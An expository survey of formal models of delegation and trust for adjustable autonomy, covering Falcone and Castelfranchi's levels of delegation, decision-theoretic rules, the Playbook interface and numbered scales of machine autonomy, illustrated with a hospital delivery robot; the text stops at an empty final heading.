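# Formal models of delegation and trust for adjustable autonomy in human-machine systems

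## What adjustable autonomy is and what a theory of it must specify

Adjustable autonomy is the practice of changing how much a machine decides for itself while it works with people or other machines. The term comes from artificial intelligence and robotics, where related work is also called sliding autonomy, adaptive automation or variable autonomy. Stanford University hosted a symposium on the subject in March 1999. The call for papers defined adjustable autonomy as "dynamically adjusting the level of autonomy of an agent depending on the situation", and noted that the best level of control over a machine in a human team may vary over time. An agent here is a person, robot or program that perceives its surroundings and acts on them.

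This definition does not specify what a level of autonomy is, how many levels there are, or what should prompt a change of level. In their symposium paper, *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi proposed deriving the answers from an explicit theory of delegation and trust.

A theory of adjustable autonomy has to handle cases like this hypothetical one. At 13:30 a nurse asks a hospital robot to bring a drug from the pharmacy to her ward by 14:00. The job has four aspects: driving through the corridors, choosing the route, choosing a substitute if the drug is missing, and checking the delivery. The nurse could settle all of these in advance or leave them all to the robot. More plausibly, she would let the robot drive and choose the route but choose any substitute herself. She might revise that division at 13:45,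 when the robot reports that the shelf is empty.

### Self-sufficiency and freedom to decide

*The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) separates two everyday senses of "autonomy". Self-sufficiency is the capability to manage without help, and self-directedness is the freedom to decide without outside control. Neither implies the other. The early Mars rovers could do more on their own than NASA allowed, but a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them because a failure would have cost so much. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. They call the opposite error "over-trust", in which people let a machine operate freely in a situation beyond its capabilities.

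Self-sufficiency is also relative to a task and a setting. A home thermostat is self-sufficient in a living room but isn't designed to work outdoors in Antarctica. The hospital robot may drive well in every corridor but have no sound basis for choosing between two drugs.

The machine's freedom to decide is most of what a delegator can adjust during the work. The nurse can withdraw the robot's permission to pick a route in a second, but she cannot make it a better navigator by 14:00. Many current definitions of autonomy nevertheless combine this freedom with the machine's capacity to act. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines robot autonomy as a robot's capacity to perceive its environment and pursue its objectives without direct external guidance. The OECD definition cited in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) likewise refers to an ability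 to operate independently of human intervention. Because both definitions combine capacity with an absence of guidance, neither makes clear how to classify a capable machine under close supervision.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates autonomy from capability in AI agents, meaning software that uses an AI model to take actions through tools such as a web browser. It defines autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to operate without user involvement, and treats it as a design decision. Its running example varies only the user's role and holds the model, tools, environment and request constant. On this definition, a highly capable agent that must consult its user before each action has little autonomy, while an agent that can only call a calculator may have a great deal if it runs unsupervised in the background.

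Falcone and Castelfranchi also acknowledge both meanings. Their levels mainly concern the decisions a machine may make about a task someone has given it. The levels do not cover goals the machine might have of its own, or the conflicts those goals could cause.

### Delegation, trust, reliance and control

In Falcone and Castelfranchi's account, an agent delegates when it needs or likes another agent's action and includes that action in its own plan. The first agent is the delegator (their paper says "client") and the second is the delegatee ("contractor"). The delegator delegates a task, written as a pair τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the state of the world it should bring about. In the hospital example, α is carrying the drug and g is the drug being on the ward by 14:00. Delegating an action also delegates some result of it, and delegating only a result also delegates at least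 one action that produces it, even if the delegator doesn't know which.

A delegator may specify either part of the pair in full or only minimally. In closed delegation, the delegator specifies every step, including which corridor and lift to use. In open delegation, the delegator leaves the method, the timing or both to the delegatee, whose discretion consists of those decisions.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework for delegation among people and AI agents, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that a delegator assigns authority and responsibility as well as splitting a job into parts, which makes accountability for the outcome part of delegation. Bradshaw and colleagues hold that only people bear responsibility for consequences and only people decide how authority passes to machines, so the hospital is accountable if the robot delivers the wrong drug.

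Delegation calls for trust because the delegatee may fail. *Socio-Cognitive Model of Trust* defines trust as an agent's disposition, based on its beliefs about another agent, to delegate part of its plan to that agent and rely on it in a risky situation. Trust comes in degrees. For example, the nurse may be nearly certain that the robot will arrive on time but much less confident in its choice of a substitute. Trust calibration is the match between these expectations and the delegatee's actual reliability. A poor match can lead to over-trust or under-reliance, though under-reliance can also have other causes, such as a hospital rule that forbids the robot to use the lifts.

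A delegator can trust a delegatee without relying on it. For Falcone and Castelfranchi, trust is roughly the belief that the delegatee can and will do the task in time, together with a preference for having it done that way. Deciding to rely is a further step, in which the delegator adopts the goals of having the delegatee do the task and of not doing it itself. The nurse relies on the robot once she drops her own plan to walk to the pharmacy.

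Control means monitoring a delegated task and being able to intervene in it. Falcone and Castelfranchi use the word more narrowly, for an action that checks whether another action has succeeded. Control in either sense differs from decision authority, which is the right to make a given decision. A nurse who monitors a robot on a screen and can stop it has control, even while the robot has the authority to choose the route.

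### Why a fixed level fails

A hospital could fix its robot's autonomy at one level to avoid having to adjust it, but a low level is a problem when the delegator lacks something the task requires. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish weak dependence, where the delegator could do the task but prefers not to, from strong dependence, where it could not. The delegator may lack up-to-date local knowledge, expertise or the speed to react in time, or the task may require a physical skill that only works with feedback on the spot. For example, the nurse does not know that a bed is blocking the second-floor corridor, and the robot's sensors would detect it several minutes before she could find out and send an instruction.

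Close supervision also burdens the supervisor. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais write in *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture* that manual control of uninhabited vehicles usually gives good confidence in the system but puts a high workload on the operator, and that an operator in the loop does not always ensure the best performance or safety. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which reports interviews with software practitioners, one interviewee often approved an AI agent's requests without much thought, being "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something". Another said that following the agent too closely made the user more of a maintainer than a beneficiary. These individual remarks do not measure how common the habit is, but they do show that an agent can have high autonomy in practice even when a rule requires approval of every step, because the user may approve requests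 with little thought.

A high fixed level of autonomy has the opposite weakness. Mercier and colleagues associate full autonomy with lower reliability in uncertain environments. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that the more a delegatee can solve problems and choose between alternatives, the more likely it is to do something the delegator didn't expect. This would be true even of a very able machine. They add that goals, knowledge and competence are divided between people and machines, so people need autonomous machines and the machines need human supervision. For example, the robot knows where the bed is but needs the nurse to tell it that the patient is allergic to the obvious substitute.

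A fixed level of autonomy somewhere in the middle would be wrong less often, but the right level still depends on the task and the moment. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that bear on delegation, including how easily someone can verify the outcome and whether anyone can undo it, as they could a detour but not a a drug the patient has swallowed. They borrow the view from organisation studies that no single structure is best everywhere, and conclude that oversight should depend on the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) extends the point to the delegatee's record. Since people cannot approve each action in a long chain, it advises developers to relax approval requirements based on demonstrated performance instead of setting autonomy levels statically.

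Adjustable autonomy also has some experimental support. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) cites ATA-HRL, a system that learns to reassign tasks and choose autonomy modes in teams of several people and several robots, and that outperformed fixed-autonomy baselines when mission conditions changed. Results from one learned system in one family of missions do not establish that adjustment would help in hospitals. Adjustment also places new demands on the people involved, who must notice that responsibility for a decision has shifted. Bradshaw and colleagues warn that moving a function from person to machine is not a simple swap, because it changes the work of everyone around it. Adjustment is better than a good fixed level of autonomy only if a sensible policy governs when and how it happens.

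### The claim of 1999 and its five requirements

Falcone and Castelfranchi write that, for studying how to adjust autonomy, it could be useful to have an explicit theory of delegation and trust that specifies different levels of both and links them to levels of autonomy. Their claim is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiment. The claim and the future work they list yield five requirements for such a theory.

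1. **Distinct levels of delegation.** The theory has to say what a delegator can specify and what it can leave open. "Bring this box by the north lift" and "see that the ward has the drug by 14:00" should come out as different delegations.
2. **A rule that links each level to a level of autonomy.** Given the nurse's request, it should be possible to read off which decisions belong to the robot.
3. **A rule by which trust selects the level.** If the nurse trusts the robot to find its way but has never seen it handle a shortage, the theory should say what she ought to delegate.
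4. **A rule for changing the level as results come in.** An empty shelf at 13:45 or a robot stuck outside a lift should be able to widen or narrow the robot's discretion before the task is over.
5. **Separate levels for different aspects of one task.** Driving, route, substitute and checking may each need their own setting.

The 1999 paper provides levels of delegation, from a completely specified task to a minimally specified one, and a rule that relates them to autonomy. The delegatee is more autonomous the less specified the task is, the more checking the delegator gives up or hands over, and the more decisions it delegates. This rule ranks degrees of autonomy without measuring them, and it doesn't determine a ranking when these factors conflict, as with a robot that may choose any route but has someone checking it at every corner.

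Falcone and Castelfranchi, for reasons of space, leave to future work how levels vary with the intermediate results of cooperation and how they differ across aspects of the same task. They argue that a delegator takes back the planning or the control because it trusts some of the delegatee's capabilities and not others. They also leave modeling this to future work, and say it requires merging the theory of delegation with the theory of degrees of trust.

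Falcone (2000), in *Levels of delegation and levels of adoption*, restated the claim, saying that the theory was to specify "kinds and levels" of autonomy. This wording suits a task with several aspects better than a single scale does. Falcone and Castelfranchi's short article of the same year, *Grounding Autonomy Adjustement on Delegation and Trust Theory*, has the proposed merger in its title. *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2001) then treated adjustment as something that either party can start, in either direction and along several dimensions, and that a crisis of trust can cause.

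Engineers have already built many of the settings that such a theory would govern. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agents built on large language models, describes three common arrangements: approval before each consequential action, review afterwards, and free operation until a risk signal such as low confidence halts the agent. Operators can adjust autonomy separately for each task, tool and organisational policy, but they still need a rule for choosing among the settings.

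### Expected utility and Markov decision processes

Many proposals for such a rule draw on decision theory, which is based on expected utility. The expected utility of an option a is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes o, each multiplied by its probability: EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o). Suppose that a good delivery is worth 10 and a late one 0, and that interrupting the nurse subtracts 1. If the robot picks the route and succeeds 90% of the time, the expected utility is 9. If the nurse picks it with poorer information and succeeds 80% of the time, the expected utility is 8 − 1 = 7, so the robot should decide. Now suppose the choice is which substitute drug to deliver, where the right drug is worth 10 and a wrong one −100. If the robot chooses, again with 90% success, the expected utility is 9 − 10 = −1. If the nurse chooses and is right 99% of the time, it is 9.9 − 1 − 1 = 7.9. The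 nurse should make this decision, even though the robot is as reliable as before, because a mistake is much worse.

A Markov decision process (MDP) extends this to sequences of choices. It consists of states, actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to the next, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For the robot, a state might combine its position, the time, whether it has the drug, and who currently holds the decision about a substitute; the actions might be to drive, to ask the nurse or to wait. A solution is a policy, which assigns an action to every state. The value of a state under the best policy satisfies V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]. This is the reward now plus the expected value of what follows, with a factor γ between 0 and 1 that can give later rewards less weight.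 Because the state includes the time, the best policy may be to wait five minutes for the nurse's answer at 13:35 but not at 13:55. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the decision-maker cannot see the whole state and instead assigns probabilities to the possible states. The nurse, for example, cannot see the robot's reliability, only how its deliveries turn out.

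## Levels of delegation and the autonomy each one grants

Falcone and Castelfranchi base their levels on one relation, Delegates(A B τ), which means that agent A delegates task τ to agent B. The task τ is a pair (α, g) of an action and a result, so the relation has four parameters, including the two agents. They had already argued in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998) that the notion of autonomy should be based on different kinds and levels of delegation. How much autonomy B has therefore depends on what A has delegated and how.

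### Weak and strict delegation

In weak delegation, A relies on something B will do anyway. There is no request and no agreement, and A does not even influence B. Suppose the hospital robot makes a regular round that takes the day's stock from the pharmacy past the ward, and the nurse counts on that round to bring her drug. She has weakly delegated the delivery, although the robot has no record of her plan. The definition has six conditions:

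1. A has the achievement of τ as a goal.
2. A believes that another agent, B, has the power to achieve τ.
3. A believes that B will achieve τ in time and, if B is the kind of agent that has intentions, that B intends to.
4. A prefers to achieve τ through B.
5. A has the goal of achieving τ through B.
6. Because of that goal, A also has the goal of not achieving τ itself.

Conditions 1 to 4 amount to A's trust in B, and conditions 5 and 6 amount to A's decision to rely on B. All six describe A's mind, so B can be a machine with no beliefs. Weak delegation grants B no autonomy, because B was already acting on its own and A has given it nothing it could later withdraw. If someone cancels the robot's round, the nurse finds out only when the drug doesn't arrive.

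Strict delegation requires an agreement. Before it, A wants τ, believes B can achieve it and prefers to have B do it, and B believes that it can. After the agreement, these facts become mutual beliefs, meaning that A and B both believe them, each believes that the other does, and so on. They also mutually believe that A expects B to succeed in time, that A will not do the task itself, that B has a social commitment to A to achieve τ, and that B intends to achieve it for A. In a robot, the commitment might be an accepted job stored with the nurse's name and a deadline, so that the robot can at least look up whom to inform when the shelf is empty.

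Some cases fit neither definition. Suppose the robot restocks any empty tray it sees, and the nurse moves an empty one into view of its camera. This isn't weak delegation, because she has influenced the robot, but she hasn't reached an agreement with it either. The 1999 paper has no separate category for influence without agreement.

Longin and Nguyen, in *Delegation as a communicative act*, agree that a delegator relies on another agent's action, but they argue that delegation is also a communicative act, close to a request or an order. On their account, the delegator, A, must intend to tell the other agent, B, that A is relying on B and that B now has permission to act. B was forbidden to act before the delegation, and A must have the authority to grant the permission. In their example, a car owner who asks a mechanic to repair the car permits the mechanic to work on it. In a stronger form,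 A imposes an obligation instead, as when a company president sends an employee to represent the firm at a press meeting.

Their formal logic explicitly links the two forms. It defines permission to do α as the absence of an obligation not to do α, and its axioms rule out conflicting obligations, so an order to do α always carries permission to do it. The logic also requires less trust than Falcone and Castelfranchi's 1999 definitions, in which A believes that B will succeed. Here, A needs only to think it possible that B will act.

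This dispute is partly about how widely to use the word "delegation". In *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, Castelfranchi describes his notion as broader and more basic than the institutional one, in which the delegator also empowers the delegatee and passes on resources and some responsibility. But Longin and Nguyen's emphasis on permission suits adjustable autonomy well, because a nurse can narrow a permission she has granted, whereas she can adjust a weak delegation only by ceasing to rely on the robot or starting to negotiate with it. Falcone and Castelfranchi's 2001 article on the human in the loop incorporates this difference into the theory by listing the strength of the delegation among the factors in autonomy, along with its openness, the degree and kind of control, and the delegatee's freedom to start or reopen negotiation.

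### What the delegator can leave open

The most important choice is how fully to specify the task. Delegation can fall anywhere between closed, which Falcone and Castelfranchi also call "pure executive", and the most open kind, where B receives only an abstract action or a result.

Open delegation of an ordinary action always involves what they call meta-actions, or actions about other actions. B has to search for a plan and apply it, and sometimes choose between plans. They also argue that no delegation to an autonomous agent is completely closed, since the agent must monitor and adapt its own movements. For example, a robot on a prescribed route still has to slow down behind a trolley.

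A and B may also read the same specification at different levels of detail. The robot could take "Bring the drug to the ward" to mean the ward's entrance, while the nurse means the locked cabinet. If neither notices the difference, they will disagree about how much the nurse left the robot to decide, and the robot may stop at the door because it believes it has finished.

A delegator can also attach a condition. In "If q, do τ", A fully specifies q and leaves B to test it. The nurse might tell the robot to fetch a new box when the cabinet holds fewer than five. Falcone and Castelfranchi classify this delegation as not open, but add in a footnote that it is open if testing q is itself a complex action that needs a plan. In "If it is the case, do τ", A doesn't specify the condition. B decides what would make the action appropriate, and when and how to check whether it is. An instruction to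 restock "if necessary" has this form.

*Overlaying Governance* (2026), a recent paper on authorisation for AI agents, distinguishes full delegation, where an agent acts for a person without constraints, from conditional delegation, where the agent may use its authority only while stated conditions hold. An employee might let an email agent read her mailbox only while it operates inside the corporate network. A time limit is a special case of such a condition. An authorisation system, rather than the agent, evaluates the conditions continuously while the agent runs. Conditional delegation therefore grants less discretion than Falcone and Castelfranchi's "If q, do τ", where the delegatee tests q itself, even when q is the same.

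Someone may also have to check the result. According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, A can check it itself, delegate the check to B, delegate it to a third agent, or give up the check so that nobody does it. The nurse could look in the cabinet herself, have the robot scan it, ask a colleague to look, or assume that the drug is there. Often nobody states the choice, because the parties' roles or earlier dealings already settle it.

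Finally, B may have initiative, a term that Falcone and Castelfranchi find too broad and divide into two forms. In the first, *motu proprio* (Latin for "of one's own accord"), B has discretion over when to carry out a task the delegator has requested, and decides based on its surroundings and internal state. For example, a robot may delay a delivery to recharge. In the second, spontaneous help, B acts without a request or goes beyond one, for example by offering to bring gloves because it is passing the store. Spontaneous help can change what the task is.

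### Three rules and four errands

Under the three rules of the 1999 paper, B gains autonomy when A leaves the task more open, gives up more of the checking or delegates it to B, or delegates more decisions. The first and third rules overlap because a more open task already leaves more decisions to B, but the third also covers whether and when to act. The rule about checking doesn't cover checks delegated to a third party. If the nurse asks a pharmacist to inspect the delivery, she does less work herself, but the robot is no more autonomous under any of the rules.

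Falcone and Castelfranchi also distinguish three kinds of autonomy by what the agent may decide. With executive autonomy, it may decide only how to execute a plan that someone else has completely specified. With planning autonomy, it may choose its own plan for a delegated goal. With goal autonomy, it may have or find goals.

Four requests to the hospital robot show how the rules apply.

| Request | Fixed by the nurse | Left to the robot | Who checks |
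|---|---|---|---|
| "Drive this route with this box now." | Cargo, route, moment | Steering and speed | Nurse |
| "Get this drug to the ward by 14:00." | Drug, place, deadline | Also the route, the lift and the departure time | Nurse |
| "If the ward runs low on this drug, restock it." | Drug, place | Also what counts as low, when to go and how much to bring | Robot |
| "See that the ward has what it needs." | Place | Also which supplies the ward needs | Robot |

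A robot told to "drive this route" has executive autonomy. If a bed blocks the corridor, it can stop or squeeze past, but it may not take another corridor. If it is told to "get this drug to the ward by 14:00", it has planning autonomy and may choose a detour as long as the drug arrives on time.

When the nurse says "If the ward runs low", she adds an open condition and *motu proprio* initiative. She no longer triggers each delivery and may not know that one has taken place. She has also delegated the checking, so if the scanner misreads the cabinet, the same error can affect both the robot's decision to go and its judgment that the job is done.

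The instruction "See that the ward has what it needs" borders on goal autonomy, because the robot has to find goals that nobody has given it, such as having saline on the ward by the evening. But each of these goals serves the ward, and Falcone and Castelfranchi deliberately leave out goals that the delegatee has for itself. On that reading, the robot still has planning autonomy, with a very abstract goal.

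### Why no single number ranks the levels

These four requests can be ordered by autonomy because each leaves the robot at least as much freedom in every respect as the one before it, but many pairs of delegations cannot be ordered this way.

Suppose the nurse can make one of two requests. Request X is, "Bring the drug by any route, but let me check the load on every floor." Request Y is, "Take the north corridor and the service lift, and check the delivery yourself." X grants more autonomy under the rule about openness, because the robot chooses the route, but Y grants more under the rule about checking, because the robot does the checking instead of the nurse.

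Let P(x) be the set of courses of action that a delegation x permits, D(x) the set of decisions it delegates, and K(x) the set of checks that the delegator has neither given up nor delegated to the delegatee. Then x grants at least as much autonomy as y if P(x) ⊇ P(y), D(x) ⊇ D(y) and K(x) ⊆ K(y). This relation is a partial order that leaves some pairs unranked, including X and Y.

No single number can therefore represent the levels. Suppose a score f satisfied f(x) ≥ f(y) exactly when x grants at least as much autonomy as y. Since any two numbers can be ordered, one of X and Y would have to grant at least as much autonomy as the other, and neither does. A designer could still compute a weighted score, with w₁ points for an open route and w₂ for delegated checking. X would rank higher if w₁ were larger and Y if w₂ were larger, so the designer's choice of weights would determine the ranking.

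The same problem arises within one dimension. If one robot may choose only the corridor and another may choose only the substitute drug, counting delegated decisions rates them as equal, although a hospital would view the two permissions very differently.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) defines a set much like P(x) for AI agents and calls it a delegation envelope. An action belongs to the envelope if it passes four tests, which the paper calls semantic, evidentiary, procedural and institutional. The agent may act inside the envelope, must ask at its boundary, and must escalate or abstain outside it. Because an agent often has to infer from ordinary language whether an action passes, the paper also gives a probabilistic version, in which an action a is inside the envelope if the probability that it passes all four tests is at least θ(R(a)). Here R(a) measures how serious the action is,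 and the threshold θ never falls as R(a) rises. If the threshold is 0.8 for choosing a corridor and 0.99 for choosing a drug, a robot that is 90% sure of its authority in both cases could choose the corridor but could not substitute the drug on its own. An envelope clearly grants more autonomy than a smaller one it contains, but set inclusion can't rank two envelopes if each contains an action that the other excludes.

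Numbered scales of automation avoid such gaps by grouping many arrangements under each level. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, Miller notes that one level covers a range of relatively similar relationships between people and automation. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman replace the single level with a pattern of roles and authorisations attached to tasks. Such a pattern fits the partial order better because it can give the machine one part of a job and withhold another.

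The instruction "give the robot more autonomy" therefore has a definite meaning only when the change widens the robot's freedom in some respect and narrows it in none. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *Tuning the Collaboration Level with Autonomous Agents*, likewise ask at which level a change in the delegation enlarges or restricts autonomy.

### Playbook: choosing how deep to specify

The Playbook interface lets an operator specify a task as fully or as loosely as the situation requires. Its designers modeled it on sports, in which a coach calls a play that all the players know and they work out the details within its limits. Prototypes for teams of unmanned combat aircraft and for small ground robots date from 2000. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) applied it to the control of several vehicle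 teams.

The design depends on a task hierarchy that the operator and the machine share. Miller and Parasuraman argue that delegation requires such a model because the supervisor uses it to delegate at various levels. Whole missions are at the top. Each mission divides into subtasks, which divide again until they are simple behaviours that the vehicle's control software can carry out.

Miller's *Delegation Architectures* (2005) works through an example mission called "airfield denial". The operator selects this mission type and must supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The operator can then press "Finish Plan" to have an automated planner fill in the rest. Alternatively, the operator can open the subtask of flying in and specify whether the aircraft travel in formation or dispersed, then open the take-off within that subtask and set altitude limits, and so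 on down to the simple behaviours. The operator can hand over to the planner at any point. If the planner cannot meet all the instructions, for example because the target is too far away for the fuel on board, it reports this.

Partial plans in Playbook are a working example of the partial order. One operator might specify the inbound flight and leave the attack to the planner, while another specifies the attack and leaves the inbound flight to the planner. Both plans reach the same depth in the hierarchy, but they leave different decisions to the planner.

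Miller lists five ways to delegate, each with a matching duty for the subordinate:

- With a goal, the subordinate must achieve it by any available means or report that it can't.
- With a plan, the subordinate must follow it, whatever the outcome, or report that it can't.
- With a negative constraint, the subordinate must avoid certain actions or states if possible.
- With a stipulation, the subordinate must include certain actions or states if possible.
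- With a policy, the subordinate receives a statement of how good or bad various outcomes would be, and must get the best value it can.

Delegating by goal corresponds to specifying only g in Falcone and Castelfranchi's task, and delegating by plan corresponds to specifying only α. The two differ most when something goes wrong. If its usual lift breaks down, a robot given the goal of getting the drug to the ward should look for another lift, while a robot given a plan to use that lift should report that it cannot proceed. Constraints and stipulations are ways to reach the intermediate degrees of specification that the 1999 paper mentions but does not describe. The aircraft prototype implemented plans and stipulations, and Miller expected that adding goals and negative constraints would need only modest changes to the design.

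With a policy, the delegator leaves the choice to the delegatee but specifies how to value the options. Miller describes a separate system in which commanders set priorities for scarce communications bandwidth. A general rule might give requests for weather information an importance of 0.2, while a more specific rule gives 0.8 to weather requests that come from a reconnaissance task and go from a named satellite to a named division. The system applies the first rule that matches, and the most specific rules normally come first. A hospital could tell its robot that a late painkiller is worse than a late box of gloves, without deciding any delivery in advance. This kind of guidance makes the robot's choices easier to predict, but the 1999 dimensions do not distinguish it from leaving the decision open.

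The evidence that Playbook helped its operators was thin in 2005. Miller reports that operators could get a viable plan for several aircraft from the prototype with as few as five selections, but this does not show whether the plans were good or whether the operators understood them. He describes the work as proof of concept and says it had not yet had a rigorous evaluation with people in the loop to demonstrate improved performance, "if any". He also cites a study by Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, then in press, in which people supervised several robots in a game called RoboFlag. According to its title, a flexible delegation interface enhanced system performance.

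Miller and Parasuraman (2007) concluded that delegation was a viable way to improve performance while keeping the operator's workload manageable. They drew on a prototype, a usage scenario and an analysis of delegation between people. The workload claim especially needs measurement, because deciding how much to specify is also work. Parasuraman and Miller (2006) warn that automation can increase workload and training requirements and reduce people's awareness of the situation. Miller adds that delegating to a badly trained or mismatched subordinate can cause more work than it saves.

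### The cost of openness

The risk of an unexpected result, which Falcone and Castelfranchi treat as the drawback of open delegation, can grow quickly with the number of decisions left open. Suppose the robot has a 90% chance of making the choice the nurse would have made, independently for each decision. If she leaves five decisions to it, the whole errand will go as she expected only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

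Delegating only part of a plan adds to the uncertainty, because the delegatee may not know the other parts and the delegator may not know how the delegatee has filled in the delegated part. Falcone and Castelfranchi note that the two may then be carrying out a plan that nobody knows in full, although at least one agent knows each part. For example, a nurse who lets a robot choose its own route may have arranged for a colleague to meet it at the north lift, which the robot then doesn't use.

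An unexpected result isn't always worse. Some of the robot's departures from the nurse's choices will be detours around a blocked corridor that she did not know about, and allowing these detours is the reason to leave the route open. Others will be mistakes, or sensible choices that upset something else in her plan. Miller similarly argues that more specific instructions generally bring the result closer to what a commander wants, but not always. For example, if the nurse prescribes the north lift and it is out of order, the robot can't deliver the drug.

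## Scales of machine autonomy and how delegation levels fit them

Engineers and regulators often describe a machine's autonomy with a numbered scale instead of listing the decisions it may make. Delegations form only a partial order, so any scale that ranks them all must omit some of the differences between them, and the four main scales omit different ones.

### Four scales

The best-known scale goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people control undersea vehicles, especially their manipulators and sensors, from a distance. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a later version in 2000, which Frasheri, Cürüklü and Ekström reproduce in *Analysis of Perceived Helpfulness in Adaptive Autonomous Agent Populations*. Its levels are roughly these:

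1. The human makes every decision and takes every action without help.
2. The computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. The computer narrows them down to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always informs the human afterwards.
8. The computer acts and informs the human only if asked.
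9. The computer acts and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and ignores the human.

Different levels of the scale measure different things. Levels 2 to 4 cover the options the computer presents, levels 5 and 6 cover the human's power to approve or veto, and levels 7 to 9 cover what the computer reports afterwards. These can vary independently. For example, a hospital robot could wait for a nurse's approval and then never report how the delivery went, which fits level 5 before the action and level 10 after it.

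A level of autonomy describes one decision at a time. When a nurse tells a robot to drive a set route, the choice of route is at level 1 while the robot's steering is close to level 10. Miller and Parasuraman argued that autonomy scales are most useful when a designer applies them to each subtask, and that a single level for a whole system is an average over its tasks.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replaced the single setting with four. In their model, a system acquires information, analyses it, selects a decision and implements the action, and a designer can automate each function to a different degree. The hospital robot might scan the pharmacy shelf by itself, help compare the drugs in stock, leave the choice to the nurse and drive back on its own. Designers using the model judge a system mainly by its consequences for human performance, and then by criteria such as the automation's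 reliability and how harmful a bad outcome would be.

Splitting the scale into four functions makes the order partial again. If each function has ten levels, there are 10,000 possible profiles, and one profile is clearly at least as automated as another only if it is at least as high on all four functions. Two profiles picked at random can be ranked this way with probability 2 × 0.55⁴ − 0.0001, or about 18%.

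Beer, Fisk and Rogers adapted the idea of an autonomy scale to robots in *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2014). Their levels depend on how the human and the robot share sensing, planning and acting. The ten levels are manual operation, teleoperation, assisted teleoperation, batch processing, decision support, shared control with human initiative, shared control with robot initiative, executive control, supervisory control and full autonomy. In batch processing, the human makes the plan and the robot carries it out. When the robot has difficulty in shared control with human initiative, a person monitoring it steps in, whereas in shared control with robot initiative, the robot asks for help.

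The levels are not always ordered by how much the human is involved. Supervisory control ranks above executive control, even though it has a person watching the robot continuously and able to override it, while under executive control the person may do no more than set a goal. The taxonomy is still a reference point for robot autonomy. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) cites it alongside a newer scale for AI agents.

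Feng and colleagues published that newer scale in 2025 through the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. It ranks agents by the user's role. Its running example is an agent that helps research and write a report on generative AI use in the United States.

- At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and drives the work. The agent helps on request, or makes suggestions that it carries out only after approval.
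- At level 2 the user is a collaborator. User and agent divide a shared plan between them, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time.
- At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent makes the plan and asks for advice, and the user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over.
- At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent contacts the user only about obstacles it can't resolve, such as a missing password, or to get a signature for a consequential action.
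- At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise affect the work.

An observer at level 5 has minimal control but no decision authority. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They allow exceptions, such as agents in a closed simulation or agents working with material so complex that a user's intervention would introduce errors.

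### Where the delegation dimensions appear

The table sets the scales against four features of a delegation.

| Feature of the delegation | Ten levels of automation | Four functions | Robot taxonomy | User roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification: what the delegator fixes in advance | Absent; the scale takes the decision as given | Absent | Partly covered: the human supplies a plan in batch processing, a goal in executive control | Partly covered: who drafts and edits the plan |
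| Discretion: which decisions the delegatee may make | Covered, for one decision at a time | Covered by the level of decision selection | Covered by who does the planning | Covered by the user's role |
| Checking: who verifies the result | Absent; levels 7 to 9 cover only reporting | No separate function | Monitoring during the task, but not a check of the result | Partly covered: the user can review the work, but need not |
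| Initiative: who may start the action | Absent | Absent | Covers who starts an intervention, not who starts the task | Mostly fixed: the user makes the initial request |

All four scales cover discretion, but they cover checking and initiative much less well. Two machines at the same level can therefore need quite different supervision.

Suppose a cardiac ward and a surgical ward each have a robot that restocks the drug cabinet and then always informs a nurse. Both robots are at level 7 of the ten-level scale. On the cardiac ward, the nurse counts the boxes in the cabinet after each message. On the surgical ward, the robot counts them with its own scanner and includes the number in the message. If a scanner misreads a label, the cardiac nurse can catch the error, but the surgical nurse probably won't. Under Falcone and Castelfranchi's rule about checking, the surgical ward's robot is more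 autonomous.

Initiative can vary just as much. At level 5, a robot carries out its suggestion once a nurse approves. One hospital might allow suggestions only when a nurse asks for them, while another lets the robot wake the night nurse when a shelf is running low. The nurse has the same power to refuse in both hospitals, but the robot can interrupt her only in the second.

The Knight scale has this gap because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request for the agent's services, so every level begins with a request. Under this definition, an agent that starts a task nobody asked for has no user, unless an earlier standing instruction counts as the request. At level 1 the agent may proactively suggest help, but only with work the user has already begun.

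### Capability, permission and dependence

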